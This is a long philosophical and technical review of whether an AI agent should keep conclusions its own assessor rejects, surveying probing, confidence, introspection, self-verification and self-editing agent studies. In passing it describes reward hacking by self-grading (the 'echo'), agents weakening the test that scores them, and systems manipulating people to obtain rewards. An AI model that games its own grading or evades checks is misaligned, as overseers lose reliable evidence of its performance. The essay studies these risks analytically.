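Anyone who builds a reasoner has to decide what it will do when it gets a warning like Aisha's. One option is a veto, which withdraws any conclusion that the reasoner's own assessment rejects. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) describes a case where this can go wrong. An agent examines the source code of a software library and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but finds no particular error. The warning is misleading in this case, but the agent's assessor, the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, sensibly accepts it. A veto would then withdraw the agent's correct conclusion that the library has a security flaw.

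The best defence of the veto treats it as a policy and accepts some losses of this kind. An agent that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones must either heed them all or ignore them all, and if most are accurate, it does better to heed them. Lasonen-Aarnio similarly criticises akratic people for showing a disposition that usually leads to error, even though their beliefs may fit the evidence on one occasion. A disposition to heed only the accurate warnings would be better, but she holds that people can't normally have one, because they would need to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect.

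Agolli points out that the defence needs a stronger premise. An agent that can tell the warnings apart, even imperfectly, might do better by using that ability than by heeding every warning. The defence must therefore assume that the agent can't tell them apart well enough to do better, a premise Agolli calls No Discrimination.

The premise can fail if the agent is sensitive to errors in a way that its assessor is not. Agolli calls an agent dissociated if two conditions hold:

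- When someone challenges a conclusion, the agent decides whether to keep it by using an internal signal that carries information about whether its reasoning was sound.
- The assessor can't consult the signal and has no record of how reliably the agent keeps the right conclusions.

"Sound" here means that the reasoner used its information competently, even if that information was misleading. Measurements of language models make such a division plausible, but they don't show that any current system meets both conditions after a credible warning.

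### A thousand warned conclusions

Agolli tests the policy defence on 1,000 conclusions, each of which has drawn a warning. Nine in ten warnings are right, so 900 conclusions rest on unsound reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and giving one up scores nothing. The signal is present for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the unsound ones.

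| Policy | Sound kept | Unsound kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep those with the signal | 95 | 45 | +50 |

The policy defence is right that the agent should give up every conclusion if it lacks the signal, but with the signal the agent does better by keeping 140 of them, about 68% of which are sound.

The assessor may also have information of its own. In Agolli's example, it sees the result of a fallible check on each inference, and the agent doesn't use that result when deciding what to keep.

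| Signal | Check | Sound | Unsound | Agent | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | favourable | 38 | 1 | keeps | approves |
| present | unfavourable | 57 | 44 | keeps | rejects |
| absent | favourable | 2 | 19 | gives up | approves |
| absent | unfavourable | 3 | 836 | gives up | rejects |

The assessor approves a conclusion if, given the result of the check, it is more likely than not to be sound. Of 1,000 conclusions, 60 get a favourable check, and 40 of those are sound. Of the other 940, 60 are sound. The assessor therefore approves the 60 with a favourable check and rejects the other 940. It is right about 40 of those it approves and 880 of those it rejects, or 920 in total.

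A veto makes a difference only in the second row, where the assessor rejects 101 conclusions that the agent would otherwise keep. The veto removes 57 sound conclusions and 44 unsound ones, which cuts the score from 50 to 37. The assessor's high overall accuracy comes mostly from the 836 unsound conclusions in the last row, which the agent gives up without a veto. That accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the assessor should overrule the agent.

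The example also answers Lasonen-Aarnio's criticism for an agent of this kind, because the agent does not simply disregard the assessor's rejections. Among the conclusions the assessor rejects, the agent keeps 95% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones.

### Why the conflict doesn't show what to repair

Suppose an agent auditing a company's accounts finds two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that the company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in this ledger aren't unique. Its assessor correctly judges the conclusion unsupported, but the agent keeps it. This conflict has the same form as the one about the software library, but here the agent should give up the conclusion.

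Counting conflicts across many cases doesn't show whether the conclusion or the assessment should give way. Agolli compares two populations of 1,000 warned conclusions. In each, 100 conclusions are sound, the assessor rejects all 1,000, and the agent keeps 140. The populations differ only in how many of those 140 are sound. The table shows the effect of two repairs, a veto and an "echo", which makes the assessor approve whatever the agent keeps.

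| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Sound conclusions among the 140 kept | 95 | 45 |
| Score before a veto | +50 | −50 |
| Score after a veto | 0 | 0 |
| Correct assessments before an echo | 900 | 900 |
| Correct assessments after an echo | 950 | 850 |

The veto harms the agent in the first population and helps it in the second, while the echo does the reverse. Yet the accuracy of the warnings, the number of conflicts and the full pattern of verdicts are the same in both. A rule that uses only this information will make the same repairs in each population, so it can't be right for both. To choose correctly, the designer needs to know how many of the disputed conclusions are sound.

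Training an agent to make its conclusions and assessments agree has the same weakness, because either a veto or an echo would earn the reward. Agreement can even fall when an agent improves. If the auditing agent's assessor had missed the mistake about identifiers, learning to spot it would create a new conflict.

### A check instead of a withdrawal

Agolli proposes a principle called Comparative Authority, under which an agent that holds a conclusion its assessor rejects has reason to examine the conclusion, but not to withdraw it automatically. Under this principle, the designer should give the assessor a veto only if there is evidence that the veto would help the agent tell sound reasoning from unsound among the conclusions it would otherwise keep.

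The 1,000 cases show why a conclusion that the assessor rejects can be worth both keeping and checking. Suppose that the agent also reports its conclusions to other investigators, and that reports score the same as kept conclusions. Before each report, it can give up 0.2 points to check whether the reasoning was sound, and withhold the report if it wasn't. Only one of the 39 conclusions that the assessor approves is unsound, so checking them would lose more points than it saved. Reporting the 101 rejected conclusions unchecked would earn 57 − 44 = 13 points. Checking them all uses 20.2 points but prevents the 44 unsound reports, which leaves 57 − 20.2 = 36.8 points.

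Adding the 50 points for the conclusions it keeps and the 37 for reporting the approved ones brings the agent's score to 123.8. It would score 100 if it ignored the assessor and reported all 140 conclusions without checking them. The assessor's criticism is therefore valuable even where it is wrong more often than right.

A longer-term repair is to let the assessor use the signal. The assessment would then show that 57 of the 101 disputed conclusions are sound, and the conflict would disappear without the agent giving up any of them. A record of how often the agent had been right to keep its conclusions would have the same effect. Using such a record isn't bootstrapping if someone compiles it by checking the conclusions against the facts. Aisha's record of 20 correct answers was worthless because she marked her own work.

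The assessor must keep its own checks when it gains the signal, or it will only repeat what it receives. Agolli also separates belief from action. An agent may have good reason to keep a conclusion but still mark it as contested, or postpone an irreversible step until someone has examined it.

### How much depends on the numbers

According to Agolli, the signal is in general worth following only if it is more than (1 − π)w/(πv) times as likely to accompany a sound conclusion as an unsound one. Here π is the proportion of warned conclusions that are sound, v is the gain from keeping a sound conclusion, and w is the loss from keeping an unsound one. In the example, the threshold is 9 and the signal is 19 times as likely to accompany a sound conclusion as an unsound one, but modest changes to these values can make the signal no longer worth following.

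| Change to the example | Score from following the signal |
|---|---|
| No change | +50 |
| The signal marks 90% of sound and 10% of unsound conclusions | 0 |
| The warnings are right 95% of the time | 0 |
| Keeping an unsound conclusion costs 2 points | +5 |
| Keeping an unsound conclusion costs 3 points | −40 |

Giving up every conclusion always scores 0, so in the last case the original policy defence succeeds.

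The case against letting the assessor overrule the agent is even more sensitive to the penalty for an unsound conclusion. The 57 sound conclusions in dispute outweigh the 44 unsound ones only if each unsound conclusion loses less than about 1.3 points. With a penalty of 1.5 points, the veto would raise the score from 27.5 to 36.5. Many real mistakes do far more harm than the corresponding successes do good, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong dose. The example therefore refutes the claim that a generally reliable assessor should always have a veto, but it doesn't show that vetoes are usually harmful. Agolli proves that relying on the assessor alone never loses a conclusion worth keeping, whatever the gains and losses, if and only if the signal adds nothing to the information the assessor already has about soundness.

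The scoring rule also makes a conclusion worth keeping even if it is only slightly more likely than not to be sound. The disputed conclusions are sound about 56% of the time, and Agolli acknowledges that this may not justify outright belief. An agent that treated them as educated guesses could get the same score without being akratic.

The example also assumes that sound conclusions are true and unsound ones false. In practice, bad reasoning sometimes leads to true conclusions, and a signal that tracked only truth would favour them. Agolli proposes testing agents on investigations whose soundness the experimenters know, including true conclusions from bad reasoning and false ones from good reasoning. The test should measure the signal among conclusions that carry a warning and that the assessor rejects, because a veto can change the outcome only in those cases.

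### Whether there is one agent in conflict

A language model might state a conclusion in answer to one prompt and call it unjustified in answer to another. Agolli doesn't count this as akrasia, because the two outputs may not express lasting attitudes. An agent that believes the conclusion should use it as a premise in further reasoning and act on it. If the agent also holds the negative assessment, that assessment should affect how it reports the conclusion and whether it asks for a check.

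An experimenter could test whether an agent's conclusion and its assessment of that conclusion are separate attitudes by changing one influence at a time. If they are, strengthening or weakening the signal should change whether the agent keeps the conclusion, but not its assessment. Changing the evaluator's track record should change the assessment, but the agent should still keep the conclusion as long as the signal is strong.

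An agent that fails this test may be two processes that disagree rather than one akratic reasoner. The arithmetic would still apply, because it depends only on which conclusions the system keeps and how many of them are sound. The philosophical dispute would be less relevant, because Christensen, Titelbaum and Lasonen-Aarnio ask what a single reasoner may believe about its own beliefs.

Even if there is only one agent, it is unclear whether the signal is part of its evidence. If the signal is evidence, and strong enough to justify the conclusion despite the warning, the assessor is wrong about what the agent's evidence supports. Christensen could then agree that the agent should correct the assessment. If the signal is only a reliable mechanism, the agent may be right more often if it keeps conclusions it has no justification for believing. The designer would then have to choose between that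 agent and one that believes only what it can justify.

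## What language models can tell about their own judgements

Agolli's example assumes that an agent has an internal signal of sound reasoning that its self-assessment can't use. Language models are a good place to look for such a signal because researchers can read and change what happens inside them. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, passes them through a stack of layers, and uses the result to choose each next word. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the activations alone. If the probe is more accurate than the model's own report of that fact, the model contains information that it doesn't report.

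### Information about errors

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) describes probes that use a model's activations at the words of its answer to predict whether the answer is wrong. For one model on one set of questions, according to Agolli, the probe scored 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. The score is the chance that a method rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The model's own assessment was much better than guessing but did not reflect some of the information in the activations. A model may encode the correct answer and still consistently give a wrong one.

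The information that the assessment misses may apply only to particular kinds of question. Probes trained on one task did poorly on others, and the probabilities that the model gave to its own words were enough to match most of their performance across different sets of questions. A probe may therefore learn what errors look like in only one kind of question, and a researcher must train it on examples with the right answers marked.

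A later experiment found much less hidden knowledge. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used a probe to read the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B just before it answered. The probe scored 0.59 at separating right answers from wrong ones, no better than the 0.62 for the model's output probabilities. The two results are compatible, because an error may become easier to detect after the model has committed to an answer.

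### Whether confidence guides decisions

A signal matters for self-correction only if it affects what the model does. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested how Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview respond to advice. They could measure a model's confidence after hiding its first answer from it, which is impossible with people because they remember what they said. The models were more confident in an answer when they could see that they had given it. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed with them.

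In one of the Gemma models, confidence predicted whether contrary advice would change the answer, with a sharp threshold between changing it and keeping it. This resembles the first half of what Agolli calls dissociation, in which an internal signal determines which challenged conclusions an agent keeps. However, the model's confidence in an answer is inflated by having given it, which adds little to the reasons that led to it. Doyle's truth maintenance program would not allow a belief to support itself in this way.

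The 2026 experiments tested whether confidence also determines when a model declines to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and got 63.7% right. It then saw the same questions with an extra option to abstain and a false warning that some had no correct answer. It abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round was a far better predictor of where it would abstain than the difficulty of the question. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

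To show that confidence affects whether a model abstains, Kumaran and colleagues changed it directly in Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between the model's activations on questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and with low confidence, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered 500 new questions. The share of questions on which it abstained fell from 66.5% at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0% at the highest. Accuracy on the questions it answered also fell, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

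Each model also rated its confidence in words after seeing its own answer. In all four models, these ratings helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for output probabilities, though the ratings were worse at predicting whether the answer was right. The ratings correlated only weakly with the output probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4). A model's self-assessment and its tendency to answer can therefore draw on partly different information, as Agolli's argument requires, but here both influenced the decision.

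*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from a test that penalised wrong answers. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points. A model with confidence c should answer only when c − (1 − c)λ is at least 0, which means when c is at least λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 10 points, it should answer only if it is at least about 91% confident. The ten models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty varied from 0.1 to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more, the models' decisions matched the best choice given their stated confidence between 12% and 62% of the time.

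Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. Their figures support the second claim better than the first. GPT-4.1-mini's average stated confidence on the hard questions was 91%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 84 percentage points on average. When the researchers applied the formula for the models, every model's score improved, but all ten stayed below zero, the score a program would get by never answering.

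In one test, Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the confidence threshold as a percentage, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to work it out from the penalty. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. With a threshold of about 46%, it still abstained half the time when its confidence was 80%. A model may be able to compare its confidence with a given threshold but not choose a threshold to suit the stakes. The wording of the instructions matters too. Gemma 3 27B almost never abstained under the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, and the researchers had to try 20 rewordings. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, telling the models to use their confidence made almost no difference.

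These studies all measure whether an answer was right, not whether the reasoning behind it was sound. A model that labels photograph 17 a cat because of the file name may be right, and justifiably confident that it is usually right about such files, but a signal of how soundly it reasoned about the animal should still be low. Agolli notes that no study has yet measured such a signal.

### Noticing a planted concept

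To judge its own reasoning directly, a model must be able to observe some of its internal states. Its descriptions of its own thinking are weak evidence that it can, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore created internal states whose content the experimenter knew in advance.

1. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it replied to a request such as "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference served as a pattern for the concept of dust.
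2. Lindsey told the model that an experimenter might plant a thought in it, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.
3. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the activations while the model replied.
4. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, reported a planted thought and named it correctly, and reported it before mentioning the word itself.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. The standard models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept. In one failure, Lindsey planted "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept had affected the reply even though the model didn't report it.

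Another of Lindsey's experiments tests whether a model can recognise its own past act. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as though the model had written it. In its next reply, Opus 4.1 disowned the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether an output was its own, so anyone who can alter those activations can make it claim an output it didn't choose.

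Lindsey ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% rate describes old models, and current ones may exceed it.

### Detecting a disturbance without inspecting it

A planted concept might make a model answer yes more often to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that this bias entirely explained the apparent success of the small model Llama 3.1 8B. It doesn't explain Lindsey's result for Opus 4.1, because planting concepts didn't make that model answer yes more often to unrelated questions. Hahami and colleagues also used a test in which a bias towards yes can't help the model. They disturbed the activations for one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing, but only when they disturbed the early layers.

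Locating a disturbance may require very little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with nine sentences on OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published versions from every stage of its training. After the model had trained on 8.4 billion words and word fragments, a probe could find the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than guessing. In the released version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The model's score fell to 37.7% when the researchers disturbed the seventh layer instead of the first.

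The probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random parameters. A large disturbance leaves traces in later activations simply because of how the network connects its parts. A model can learn to use such a trace without being able to inspect the rest of its computation. This is only a possible explanation, because the probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses the same trace.

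Models also notice that something is wrong more reliably than they identify what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test on large open models and found that the models often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tested models that process images, Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of planted concepts and never gave a false alarm, but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials. In a better result from the same paper, 31.3% of trials had a model report a planted concept, name it and not confuse it with what it saw, with three false alarms in 972 trials.

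Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) tested whether models detect the interference itself or only that their state is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but the researchers did not alter its activations directly. Four open models often reported these concepts as planted thoughts, even when told to distinguish the prompt's influence from interference. The Claude models that Lindsey tested were not available for this experiment.

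Singh and colleagues count a model as introspecting only if it has a description of its own states to work with, as a program in 3-Lisp does. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded a limit could pass many detection tests without any such description. A reasoner trying to catch its own mistakes could still make some use of such a general alarm, but it couldn't learn from the alarm which judgement to doubt or why.

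A state can also guide a model's behaviour without ever appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes planting a pain-related state in language models. The state changed what a model did, and a probe could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. Yet no way of asking about the state produced more reports than the matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. After training, a model could name the state without error. Training could therefore repair the missing access in this case, which supports Agolli's suggestion that designers should let the assessor use the signal. However, the state was unrelated to whether the model had reasoned well.

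### Predicting and explaining one's own behaviour

Self-knowledge might instead let a model predict its own behaviour better than outside observers can. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour. They had this advantage only on simple tasks, not when the behaviour was a longer response, and the training didn't improve their performance on other tasks that call for self-knowledge.

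A model could make such predictions by working out internally what it would answer and then describing that answer. This would use information that an outsider lacks, but it would amount to running the program and wouldn't require the model to represent how it reaches its answers. It would also explain why longer responses are harder to predict, since the model would have to produce the whole response internally before describing it.

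Other apparent advantages have disappeared under closer study. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that seemed able to report its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Its reports followed the style of the text it had just written, which any reader could see. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, the models' answers matched their own probabilities no better than those of other models.

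The survey also describes experiments that come closer to testing whether a model's reasoning is sound. Researchers put hints about the answer into a prompt, and the models used the hints but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of cases. In the other cases, an assessor that relied on the written reasoning would be judging an argument that didn't produce the answer, and might approve a conclusion the model had copied from a hint. The experiments show that some accounts of reasoning are inaccurate, but they don't measure how well a model can tell its good reasoning from its bad.

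### Whether checking one's own work helps

Huang and colleagues (2024) studied models that a user prompts to correct their own reasoning. Developers have since trained reasoning models to check their steps without such a prompt. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of four of these models on four sets of mathematics problems. Steps in which the model commented on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the total, and they were most common on the easiest set.

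GPT-5 labelled what these steps did. In Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of the steps rechecked an earlier result, and about 85% to 95% of those rechecks confirmed it. These figures concern the correctness of intermediate steps, which is closer to soundness than the correctness of a final answer is. They don't count errors that the rechecks missed, and they depend on the accuracy of GPT-5's labels.

A low rate of correction doesn't by itself make checking wasteful. A pharmacist who found one wrong dose in every ten prescriptions would be right to keep checking. Long and colleagues' second result is better evidence that some of the models' checking was wasted. They kept a record of whether past rechecks had found errors, and interrupted a new recheck if similar ones had rarely helped. Choosing which rechecks to stop in this way shortened the reasoning by up to 20.3%, while accuracy stayed about the same.

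Developers can also let a model's assessment of its own work determine its reward in training. Agolli notes that Africa and Ting studied this arrangement in 2025. The model can then get more reward by doing better work or by giving the same work a higher grade. The second is a form of the echo, in which the assessor learns to approve whatever the agent does. Rising grades are therefore not evidence of improvement unless someone else also grades the work.

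### Agents that rewrite how they work

Some agents go further and edit their own program. The language model inside stays fixed, while the agent changes the prompts, tools, memory and other code around it. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MetaShare*, built a system of this kind that also keeps a record of which edits helped. One round works as follows:

1. The system picks an earlier version of the agent from an archive.
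2. Up to three copies of the part that writes edits each propose a change, after reading descriptions of past edits and their results.
3. Fixed checks reject any change that doesn't apply cleanly, doesn't compile, or is too small or too large.
4. The system picks one of the remaining changes at random, and an outside test scores the new version.
5. The system records what kind of change it was and how much the score rose or fell.

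The median score was higher than that of an earlier self-editing system in all five subjects tested. On reviewing research papers, for example, it rose from 0.71 to 0.79. The information about past results accounted for part of the gain. On a set of 225 programming tasks, the full system scored 0.45, compared with 0.38 when the researchers shuffled the descriptions of failed edits so that they no longer matched their results. The agents learned what had gone wrong from test scores, though, so the experiment doesn't show that their own assessments would have worked as well.

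Bhutani and colleagues also traced one run in detail to explain how a useful edit arose, not to measure how often agents make any kind of edit. Of the first 19 edits, 12 were labelled "evaluation logic" and 7 changed the wording of prompts. None raised the score above zero. The last ten were all versions of one idea, having the agent produce several answers and take a vote. A separate program then reviewed the edits without seeing the tasks and suggested untried kinds of change. The next edit let the agent choose between language models, and its score on a 60-task subset rose to 0.5.

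This is a single run, and the label is broad. It covers changes to how the agent extracts an answer from text as well as how it judges one. A language model assigned the label, and nobody checked its accuracy. The run therefore can't show that editing one's own evaluation is useless in general, although in this case the improvement came from switching to a different model.

None of these edits could alter the outside test used to judge whether a change had helped. This protected the test from the agents but also kept them from correcting any fault in it. Bhutani and colleagues warn that such a system can amplify errors in its test. For example, an edit that made an agent more cautious might lower its score, and later versions would then learn from the record to avoid it.

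## Whether the standard of assessment must itself be open to revision

Bhutani and colleagues' self-editing agents could not edit the test that scored them. If they had been able to, they could have corrected its faults, but they could also have raised their scores by making it easier. Similarly, a reasoner that can revise the standard it uses to judge its own verdicts could correct that standard or weaken it so that more of its verdicts pass.

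### The case for revising everything

Demski (2020) argues in *Learning Normativity* that no standard should be beyond correction. "Normativity" here means correct behaviour, in the sense of what someone "should" do. Demski's main example is language. Children learn good English from speech that contains mistakes, adults who sometimes correct them wrongly, and grammar rules that have exceptions. None of these sources defines correct English, yet almost everyone learns it, and some come to write better than their teachers.

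A reasoner that learns in this way can't fully trust any single piece of feedback. If someone might have mislabelled photograph 17, the reasoner can treat the label as strong evidence rather than as certain. Mistakes about what a whole type of feedback means are harder to allow for. The reasoner might discover that one person's labels are worse just before lunch, or that people who call a photograph "weird" sometimes mean unusual and sometimes mean bad. It then has to reinterpret labels it has already received, so its rule for learning from labels can't stay fixed.

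Designers usually fix such a rule as a loss function, which scores how bad each output is. A designer who can't write down the right loss function can have the reasoner learn one from people. But the designer must then specify what counts as learning it correctly, which takes another loss function, and so on. Demski thinks each step helps, because people can give useful information at every level, but that no level has a loss function that is safe to optimise without reservation.

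People can also criticise how a reasoner reached an answer, even when the answer is right, as when a program labels photographs by their file names. A simple way to use such criticism is to add an overseer, a second part of the system that learns from people which kinds of reasoning to reject. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* objects that the overseer may be just as defective, and nothing oversees it. Adding a third part would only move the problem up a level, as in Tarski's hierarchy. Demski therefore wants a single level that accepts criticism of itself.

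Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide a way for a fault found in one hypothesis to count against others that share it. Suppose that a reasoner has ten hypotheses, each a program with probability 0.1, and three of them begin with the same faulty code. Someone finds the fault in one of the three and rules that program out. The reasoner should now suspect the other two. But the nine remaining probabilities must add up to 1, so each rises to about 0.111, including those of the two suspects. If hypotheses could also judge one another, the reasoner's trust in a hypothesis might depend on its trust in that same hypothesis. Demski finds it unclear how a single observation should then change all the probabilities.

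A later post, *Complete Feedback*, argues that if people can give only certain kinds of feedback, there will always be some bad hypotheses they can't rule out. For example, if a system learns only from rewards, no reward can rule out the hypothesis that it should manipulate people into giving rewards. In a logical inductor, a trainer could instead add any trader to the market, including one that cancels another trader's bets. Demski considers such access necessary for safety but not sufficient. The argument is about correction by people outside the system, so it doesn't show that the reasoner must be able to correct itself.

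### Recursive quantilizers

Demski proposes a design based on quantilizers to show that learning at every level is possible in principle. A quantilizer is a program that chooses a fairly good option instead of the best one. It takes a value function that scores options, a "safe" distribution from which a random choice is rarely disastrous, and a fraction q. It ranks the options in the safe distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

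Suppose the options are rules for labelling photographs, the safe distribution consists of rules people have used, and q is one tenth. If the value function mistakenly gives an absurd rule the highest score, a maximiser will choose it, but a quantilizer probably won't. If a random draw from the safe distribution is disastrous with probability c, the quantilizer's choice is disastrous with probability at most c/q, even if the value function ranks every disastrous option near the top. If c is 1 in 1,000, the risk is at most 1 in 100.

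The designer still has to supply the three inputs. Demski's recursive version produces them by quantilizing too.

1. Define a package as a bundle of four things: an answer to the problem at hand, a value function for scoring packages, a safe distribution over packages, and a fraction.
2. Begin with some distribution over packages, and draw three packages from it at random.
3. Run a quantilizer with the value function from one package, the safe distribution from another and the fraction from the third. The result is a new package.
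4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 many times gives a new distribution over packages. Use it as the starting point for another round.
5. Continue until further rounds make no difference, then draw a package and use its answer.

A distribution is stationary if three independent draws from it, put through the quantilizer, produce a package with that same distribution. It is a fixed point of the process and replaces an infinite series of levels. Whether a person criticises a value function or the way the system chooses value functions, they are giving information about packages. The method takes a lot of computation, because a single package depends on 3ⁿ starting packages after n rounds, or 243 after five.

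The process can have many fixed points, including useless and harmful ones, and the starting distribution determines which one it reaches. The system therefore learns by lowering its confidence in starting distributions that lead to packages people have criticised.

Demski concedes that the design can't reinterpret feedback, because a fixed rule converts each criticism into a change of probabilities. The packages may develop a better account of what people mean by "weird", but the system will still process that criticism by the original rule.

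A bad starting distribution can also be hard to detect. Suppose that most of the starting packages favour harmless-looking packages with subtle bugs. After a few rounds the bugs remain but the original packages have disappeared, so people who examine the stationary distribution can't find the packages that caused them. People can remove particular packages from the starting distribution, but the system can't generalise from these removals because no earlier package selected the removed ones. The starting distribution has become the unexamined top level that the design was meant to avoid. Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, adds that even a level that is open to criticism depends heavily on its initial assumptions. Two such systems may never reach the same conclusions.

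Demski's sequel, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, repairs the design by taking all feedback literally in the first round and letting later rounds reinterpret it. But repeated quantilizing weakens the safety guarantee. If each round's output served as the next round's safe distribution, the limit on the risk would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, then 1 in 10, and after three rounds there would be no limit. Later rounds might get better at recognising disasters, and if the first round had a risk of 1% and each later round had half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 2%. However, the system would be estimating these risks itself, and one bad estimate could invalidate this bound. Demski came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

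### Why a method should approve of itself

An inductive method is a rule for moving from observed cases to expectations about unobserved ones. It can also estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including its own. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis calls a method immodest if it estimates that no rival is more accurate than itself. Lewis argues that it would be unreasonable to adopt any other kind. Anyone who trusted a method that rated a rival as more accurate would have a reason to use the rival instead.

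Immodesty is easy to achieve. Suppose two methods use the same evidence, but one gives a probability of 0.7 that photograph 17 shows a cat and the other gives 0.9. Each method can use its own probability to calculate both methods' expected penalties under the Brier score, which squares a probability's distance from the truth.

| Method making the estimate | Expected penalty for 0.7 | Expected penalty for 0.9 |
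|---|---|---|
| The method that gives 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| The method that gives 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Each method has the lower expected penalty by its own estimates. A reasoner that switched methods only when its current method's estimates favored switching would therefore keep whichever one it started with.

Lewis examined whether immodesty could at least narrow the choice among a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap defined. If s of the first n photographs show cats and the rest show dogs, these methods give a probability of (s + λ/2)/(n + λ) that the next one shows a cat. The larger λ is, the more slowly the method learns. After three cats in three photographs, the method with λ = 2 gives a probability of ⅘, while the method with λ = 0 gives 1, or certainty. Under Lewis's assumptions, exactly one method in the family is immodest, but sometimes that is the method with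 λ = 0, which no sensible person would adopt.

Stephen Spielman proposed that estimates of accuracy should ignore possibilities that the evidence has already ruled out. With that change, every method in the family is immodest. Lewis's requirement can show that a method undermines itself, but meeting it is no evidence that a method is good.

### Meeting an equally good judge halfway

Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, uses a related argument to defend a fixed core. Under the halfway rule, a reasoner who disagrees with an equally good judge who has the same evidence moves to the midpoint between their two opinions. The rival stubborn rule is to keep one's own opinion. The halfway rule becomes incoherent when the disagreement is about the rule itself.

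1. A reasoner that follows the halfway rule is 60% confident that this rule is correct and 40% confident in the stubborn rule. An equally good judge is 20% confident in the halfway rule and 80% confident in the stubborn one.
2. The halfway rule covers every subject, so the reasoner moves to 40% for the halfway rule and 60% for the stubborn one.
3. The two then compare opinions about photograph 17. The reasoner is 80% confident that it shows a cat, and the judge is 20% confident.
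4. The halfway rule requires the reasoner to move to 50%.
5. But by following that rule, the reasoner has come to favour the stubborn rule, which requires it to stay at 80%.

The reasoner can't follow both rules. If it weights their answers by its confidence in each rule, it gets 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80% = 68%, which violates both.

Elga compares the halfway rule to a consumer magazine that tells readers to buy one toaster and also to follow a rival magazine, which recommends a different toaster. No fundamental rule can coherently recommend a competitor over itself, so Elga favours compromise on most subjects but not on disagreement itself. This exemption might look arbitrary, and Elga imagines a reader complaining that a magazine has rated itself the best consumer magazine for 28 years in a row. Elga replies that anyone who gives advice has to treat it as better than contrary advice, so every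 fundamental rule needs the same exemption.

The exemption makes the reasoner consistent, but it doesn't make the halfway rule more likely to be correct. An equally good judge still rejects the rule, and on any other subject the reasoner would treat such a disagreement as evidence of a mistake.

The reasoner might instead decide, from the judge's poor arguments, that the judge isn't an equal on this subject. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Thomas Kelly defends demoting a judge in this way, provided the arguments really are poor. Kelly also shows that if a reasoner may never demote a judge for disagreeing, its beliefs can depend on the order in which it learns the same facts. If it learns first about its disagreements with a friend, it might never accept the friend as an equal, and so it keeps its opinions. If it learns first about their agreements, it accepts the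 friend as an equal and must then compromise on every dispute. But a reasoner that could demote any critic at will could protect any standard from criticism.

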